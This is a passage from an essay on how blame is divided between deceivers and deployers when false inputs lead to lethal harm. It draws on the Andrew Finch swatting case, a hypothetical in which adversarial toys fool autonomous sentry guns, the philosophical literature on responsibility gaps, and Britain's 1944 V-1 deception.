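The Sedgwick County District Attorney (2018), Marc Bennett, reported that other officers also thought Finch was reaching for a weapon but held their fire because they might have hit colleagues. Some didn't shoot because they saw no gun in his hand. The officers were all responding to the same false report, so the hoax alone does not explain why Rapp fired.

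The police also missed a chance to check the story. About two minutes before the shot, a sergeant asked whether anyone had tried to call the man back, and the dispatcher said he had no number. The call had come through a city office line instead of directly to the emergency number. The sergeant began to suspect something was wrong only after the shooting, when he asked where the caller's phone was.

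Bennett concluded that the shooting "should not have happened" but did not charge Rapp. Under Kansas law, people who act to defend themselves or others are immune from prosecution unless the state can show that they acted unreasonably. Bennett thought that, given the hoax and Finch's movements, there was too little evidence that Rapp had done so. The police department also cleared Rapp and later promoted him to detective, Stafford reported in *City of Wichita settles fatal SWAT shooting for $5 million*.

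In the civil case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled in its *Memorandum and Order* (2020) that a jury could find the shooting unreasonable. The court accepted that the call had given officers good reason to suspect that Finch was armed and dangerous, but they had nothing to confirm that he was the caller or had a gun. He could have been a hostage or someone uninvolved, or there might have been no crime at all.

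Rapp appealed, arguing that he had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violate a clearly established right. Chief Judge Tymkovich (2022), in *Finch v. Rapp*, rejected this argument because earlier cases had established that an officer may not shoot an unarmed and unthreatening person, even when responding to a report of a dangerous situation. At this stage the judges had to assume the version of events most favourable to the family, so they did not decide whether Rapp had broken the law. They threw out the claim against the city because the family hadn't shown that any city policy caused the shooting.

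In March 2023, before any jury heard the case, the city council voted six to one to settle it for $5 million, according to Kansas Public Radio's *City of Wichita agrees to $5 million settlement in Andrew Finch shooting* (2023). Stafford reported that the money went to Finch's two children. The city had already won on the question of its own liability, but it paid to end the claim against its officer.

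### Holding both sides responsible

Prosecutors treated Barriss's hoax as a cause of Finch's death, and he received a 20-year sentence even though it was Rapp, the officer, who decided to fire. Rapp was still sued, and the civil courts asked separately whether he had good reason to shoot. The same approach could work when false data causes a weapon to attack the wrong person. A court wouldn't have to choose between Alpha and Beta, or wait for a verdict on one before judging the other.

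The compensation came from the city, although the people behind the hoax received most of the punishment. Gaskill was sentenced to 18 months, according to the Associated Press' *Man sentenced in 'swatting' case that led to Kan. man's death* (2022). The same office's *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* reported that Viner was sentenced to 15 months and ordered to pay $2,500 in restitution, while the city paid 2,000 times that amount. Hoax callers seldom have millions of dollars, whereas a city has a budget and often an insurer. If only the main wrongdoer had owed compensation, Finch's children might have received very little.

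### Where the comparison fails

The judges could ask what a reasonable officer in Rapp's position, with a view of the porch, would have seen and believed. A court can't apply that test to a sentry gun, so it would have to examine what the people who designed, tested and positioned the gun knew, perhaps months earlier. The comparison works better for a decision-support system, where an analyst approves a strike based on a false report.

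The police also had to follow stricter rules than soldiers do. Even if Finch had been the caller, Rapp could lawfully have shot him only if he seemed to pose an immediate threat, so it mattered that Finch's hands were empty. In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally kill an enemy fighter who isn't threatening anyone at that moment, so empty hands don't protect a villager whom a system has wrongly identified as a fighter.

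Finch's family used a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The villagers would have no such claim against Alpha if Alpha were the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Barriss, the deceiver, could also be tried in Kansas because he lived in Los Angeles. The technicians who designed the turtles would be harder to prosecute because they would be across a front line, working for a government that wanted the trick to succeed.

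## How is moral blame divided between the deceiver and the deployer?

The technicians who designed the turtles may never face a court, but they could still be to blame for the villagers' deaths. So could the officers who put guns beside a market. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have mostly worried instead that a machine will kill someone and nobody will be to blame.

### The responsibility gap

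Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. For most machines, this makes the operator responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't.

Blame is harder to assign when machines learn while in use. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that records how each stretch of ground looked and how difficult it was to cross, then uses this experience to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmers can reply that their program was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned since landing. Nobody had enough control to answer for the loss, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.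 He didn't think society could realistically give up such machines.

Matthias also discusses a program that detects lung cancer. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a tumour and accepted more false alarms in return. He thought it would be unfair to blame them for a false diagnosis if people knew the program's limits beforehand. A sentry gun that rarely overlooks an attacker but sometimes mistakes a villager for one involves the same trade-off. But unlike patients, who can benefit from the program, villagers under occupation gain little from the gun.

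Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) uses this gap in responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow thought that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death, partly because the victim's relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, so using a weapon is wrong if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes. He imagined an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers couldn't predict this because they built it to learn and decide for itself, its commander didn't control the decision, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them.

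Alpha's guns don't fit Sparrow's example because they misidentified toys as rifles. Sparrow ruled out targeting errors and gave his aircraft reasons of its own, such as revenge for destroyed robots. He accepted that less independent weapons are like long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He also thought that if makers warn buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway.

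Other philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap exists even for more independent weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, replied that Joseph Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, the armed group he led, which abducted children in central Africa. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the responsible people along the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. The victims' relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, but if that person could not have prevented the trick, their role would be closer to that of an insurer than of someone guilty of the deaths.

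### Does a guilty deceiver close the gap?

Beta's planners knew what the turtles would do, could have chosen not to hand them out, and wanted people to die. They couldn't stop the guns once the shooting began, but someone who has thrown a grenade can't stop it exploding either. Their choice to hand out the turtles is a human decision that explains why these villagers died.

Sometimes, though, nobody can find the deceiver, as with whoever framed the Tor relays. Someone is still guilty, and Sparrow allowed that it may be very hard to work out who is responsible for a particular death. He objected to weapons for which this is typically impossible. If most deceptions stayed hidden, an easily deceived weapon could come close to this, and victims' relatives would rarely get the answer he thinks they deserve.

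A deceiver may also not have foreseen any deaths. Suppose Beta's soldiers wear a patch that hides them from Alpha's drones. A child picks up a lost patch, and Alpha's sentry guns, which use different software from the drones, label it as a grenade. If both armies took reasonable care, finding someone to blame is no easier than in the Mars example.

Even when the deceiver is known and wanted the deaths, someone is still responsible for the decision to use a weapon that a toy could fool. Someone other than Beta put the guns beside a market and let them fire without a soldier's approval.

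### A careless deployer and a careful one

Whether Alpha shares the blame depends partly on what it knew. Consider two cases in which Beta wants the villagers dead and the same people die. In the first, a careless commander has read that patterned toys fooled the same guns in another town, but he leaves the guns running because he doesn't want to spare soldiers to take their place. In the second, a careful commander's army trained the guns on deceptive patterns and paid a team to spend months trying to fool them, but Beta found a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed.

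Beta seems to bear all the blame when the commander was careful, but not when he was careless. One view blames Beta alone in both versions, because its deliberate act came between Alpha's decision and the deaths. Courts sometimes use a similar idea to decide who caused a harm. The view is appealing because people shouldn't become guilty just because somebody else misuses what they have done. Otherwise an enemy could make a decent army guilty whenever it liked. But the careless commander knew how an enemy could use his guns and had the power to switch them off. Similarly, a zookeeper who hears that someone has been opening cages at night, and still leaves the lion's cage unlocked, shares the blame even if someone else opens the door.

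Another view is that Alpha shares the blame because every army should expect its enemies to try to deceive it. This applies well to the careless commander. The careful one didn't expect this trick, but he did know that image classifiers have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If that knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, no army can use such a weapon without blame. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would welcome that conclusion, but the argument would also count against many other weapons.

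Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given its costs and the risks it creates. For example, if a bridge collapses in a flood that engineers expect only once in 300 years, its builders may have done nothing wrong. For an autonomous weapon, Simpson and Müller argue that the risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as technology allows. If a weapon meets both requirements and still kills a civilian, they think nobody is to blame except anyone who created the conditions it couldn't handle, as Beta did.

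The comparison with human soldiers is difficult when there is an enemy involved, because floods don't look for the weakest bridge. Suppose human guards would wrongly kill ten villagers a year, while the guns would kill only two by accident. The guns look much safer. But suppose that a successful deception would kill 40 villagers, and that there is a 20% chance of one each year. The expected number of deaths is then:

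2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10

The guns no longer have an advantage. Deception would probably become more likely as more towns got the guns, because a trick that works on all the guns is worth more effort. A fair comparison would also have to include deaths caused by deceiving the human guards.

Blaming Alpha more need not mean blaming Beta less, although both views so far treat blame as something the two must divide. Compensation is divided in that way. If a court awards a family $1 million, every dollar Alpha pays is a dollar Beta doesn't have to. But if a guard sleeps through a murder he was supposed to prevent, we can blame him severely without thinking any better of the murderer. Similarly, Beta is to blame for deliberately killing villagers, and the careless commander for risking their lives. Simpson and Müller take a similar view of child soldiers, whose killings may be the responsibility of many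 people at once.

| View | Alpha knew of the weakness | No reasonable test would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Beta's deliberate act puts all the blame on Beta | Only Beta is to blame, although Alpha could have prevented the deaths | Only Beta is to blame |
| Alpha shares the blame because armies should expect deception | Both are to blame | Both are to blame if it is enough to know that undiscovered weaknesses exist |
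| Blame isn't a fixed sum | Beta is fully to blame for the killing, and Alpha for its recklessness | Beta is fully to blame, and Alpha is too if the guns were unacceptably dangerous |

The last view gives the most believable answers in both versions, but deciding whether the careful commander did anything wrong also requires a standard of care, such as Simpson and Müller's.

We would expect the deaths to trouble even a careful commander who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by. The commander owes the families an honest account of what happened. He also has to switch off the guns, because leaving them running now would make him no different from a careless commander.

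Similar questions arise when a person approves the strike. Sparrow discussed fighter pilots who rely on software to sort radar returns into friends and enemies, and asked whether they are still responsible if the information is wrong. An analyst who ignores an obvious contradiction deserves some blame, but one who has only three minutes and no way to check the data deserves much less. In that case, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job that way.

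### Are these weapons too complex to secure?

If no amount of care could protect autonomous weapons from an enemy, no deployer could count as careful, because every deployer would have knowingly taken the risk. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015), Michał Klincewicz argued for something close to that premise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers because they don't suffer from stress or anger. Klincewicz replied that to obey the laws of war, a robot would have to work out which of the countless facts around it matter. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

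He illustrated it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too, and the bomb explodes. Engineers then build a robot that works out all the side effects of its actions before it moves. This robot is still working through them, having just established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, when its bomb explodes.

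Klincewicz thought that software able to avoid both mistakes in battle would be enormously complex. Complex programs tend to have more bugs, which hackers can use to take control. The abilities that would make a robot ethical would therefore also make it easier to hijack, and he concluded that the only workable protection was never to deploy it. An army could cut off the robot's communications to keep hackers out, but he thought this would restrict it to fairly predictable places, such as deserts or the open sea.

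Klincewicz's argument is about hacking, not false inputs. Deception strengthens it in one way, because the turtle fools the software through the camera, which a sentry gun can't work without. But this kind of deception doesn't depend on complex software, since Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a simple linear classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s. Klincewicz also assumed that hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the rules, and admitted that this needed a more rigorous defence than he had given.

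People can deceive soldiers too, just as Tyler Barriss sent armed police to Andrew Finch's door using only a phone. An army that gave up everything an enemy could exploit would have to give up soldiers, so the fact that someone can fool a weapon doesn't prove that using it is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends partly on how much harm deception would do compared with the alternative. An object that fools one automated gun will probably fool every gun with the same software, whereas only one of the officers outside Finch's house fired. But an army that discovers the trick may be able to correct all its guns at once.

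### Britain's false reports about the flying bombs

Some deceivers are trying to save lives. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The bombs' guidance was poor, and German aircraft couldn't fly over the city to see where they landed, so the Germans asked their spies in London, many of whom were secretly working for Britain. *London Under Attack* (Susanne Burri, 2016) recounts that British officials thought the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross, in the centre, but found that the bombs were landing on average about four miles to the south-east, in Dulwich.

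Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired a committee on home defence, proposed that the double agents choose which V-1s to report so that the Germans would think they were overshooting. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the average point of impact could move about six miles further south-east, away from the most crowded districts. The agents couldn't invent their reports because, as telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014) points out, the Germans would have caught them lying about hits on famous buildings, and some V-1s carried radio transmitters that gave the Germans their own data.

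Officials estimated that the plan would save 2,200 lives a month compared with giving the Germans an accurate picture, and 1,600 compared with letting them believe they were on target. The military chiefs supported it, but the War Cabinet turned it down in late July. The ministers thought the government had no right to authorise a plan that would bring more bombs down on parts of south London, and that "their position would be indefensible" if this came out, though they didn't doubt that it would work. Forces War Records names Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, among those who were uneasy.

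The ministers told the agents' handlers to confuse the Germans instead. Findlater Stewart objected that this was impractical, and in mid-August the ministers partly gave way. They now allowed the agents to encourage the Germans to believe that they did not need to lengthen the range.

Historians disagree about how much difference the false reports made. Forces War Records credits them with moving the bombardment away from central London and saving many lives. German records partly support this, showing that German intelligence thought the V-1s were hitting central London when their average point of impact was about eight miles to the south-east. But the bombs had been falling short before the plan began, so the reports may have done more to stop the Germans from correcting their aim than to change it. British fighters, guns and balloons also brought down many V-1s on the way, which affected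 where the bombs fell.

The official estimates were probably too high. V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain, most of them in the 11 weeks or so before Allied troops overran the launch sites in France. If the deception saved 2,200 lives a month during that time, accurate reports would have roughly doubled the number of deaths. That is possible, but it would mean a handful of spies made as much difference as any of London's other defences.

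### Redirecting harm and aiming it

Burri asks whether the ministers had a good moral reason to object. They might have believed that nobody should interfere with an evil plan if interfering endangers innocent people who would otherwise be safe. She rejects this principle because it would rule out every war of self-defence. The ministers didn't follow it either, since confusing the Germans would also have changed who died.

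She finds a better reason in equality. A government owes all its citizens equal protection, and this plan would have meant knowingly putting most of the danger on one part of the population. Her later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, also defends the ministers' qualms. But in her view they gave equality too much weight. Confusing the Germans would have saved fewer lives and still left some people in more danger than others, though it would have been harder to predict whom. She concludes that redirecting the bombs was the better choice.

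If the plan worked, some people in south London died because of it. One way to distinguish this from aiming at them is to ask whether the deceivers would have minded if nobody had died. Findlater Stewart would have been delighted if every V-1 had landed in an empty field, whereas Beta's plan needed villagers to die. The V-1s were also coming whatever the agents wrote, while Alpha's guns would not have fired without the turtles. Some lawyers make a similar distinction when they call deflecting a missile a parry.

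But these differences don't always excuse the deceiver. A fighter who hides by copying his calling pattern onto a stranger's phone doesn't want the stranger dead, and he didn't send the drone. Yet he protects himself by making someone who has taken no part in the fighting the target instead. He can't use the best argument for the British plan, which was that officials expected far fewer people to die, not merely that the bombs would land somewhere else.

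None of this reduces Germany's blame. Its forces were deliberately bombing a city, and they would have been just as guilty if every V-1 had landed where they aimed it. A deployer has a better claim to be another victim of the deception if it was trying to avoid civilians.

### What human shields have in common with the turtles

Fighters sometimes hide among civilians or force them to stay near a target. Simpson and Müller expected some to do this against autonomous weapons, either to deter an attack or to cause outrage when it came. Beta handed out the turtles to cause outrage.

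The law of war forbids using human shields, but under Additional Protocol I, when one side uses them, the other keeps its duties to those civilians. This is morally right because the civilians have done nothing to lose their protection, and one army can't give another permission to disregard their lives. For the same reason, Alpha still had duties to the villagers despite Beta's crime.

An army that faces human shields often knows that civilians are there and can decide whether the target is worth the risk to them. Alpha thought it was shooting at riflemen, so it saw no risk to civilians to weigh. Its most important duty was to check who its targets were.

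Both tactics also create a problem of incentives. If armies never fired when civilians were present, hiding behind civilians would always work, so more fighters would do it. If every successful trick forced an army to retire its guns, as happened to Alpha, deceivers would have more reason to get villagers killed. But if the deployer could put all the blame on the deceiver, it would have less reason to fix the guns or move them away from the market.
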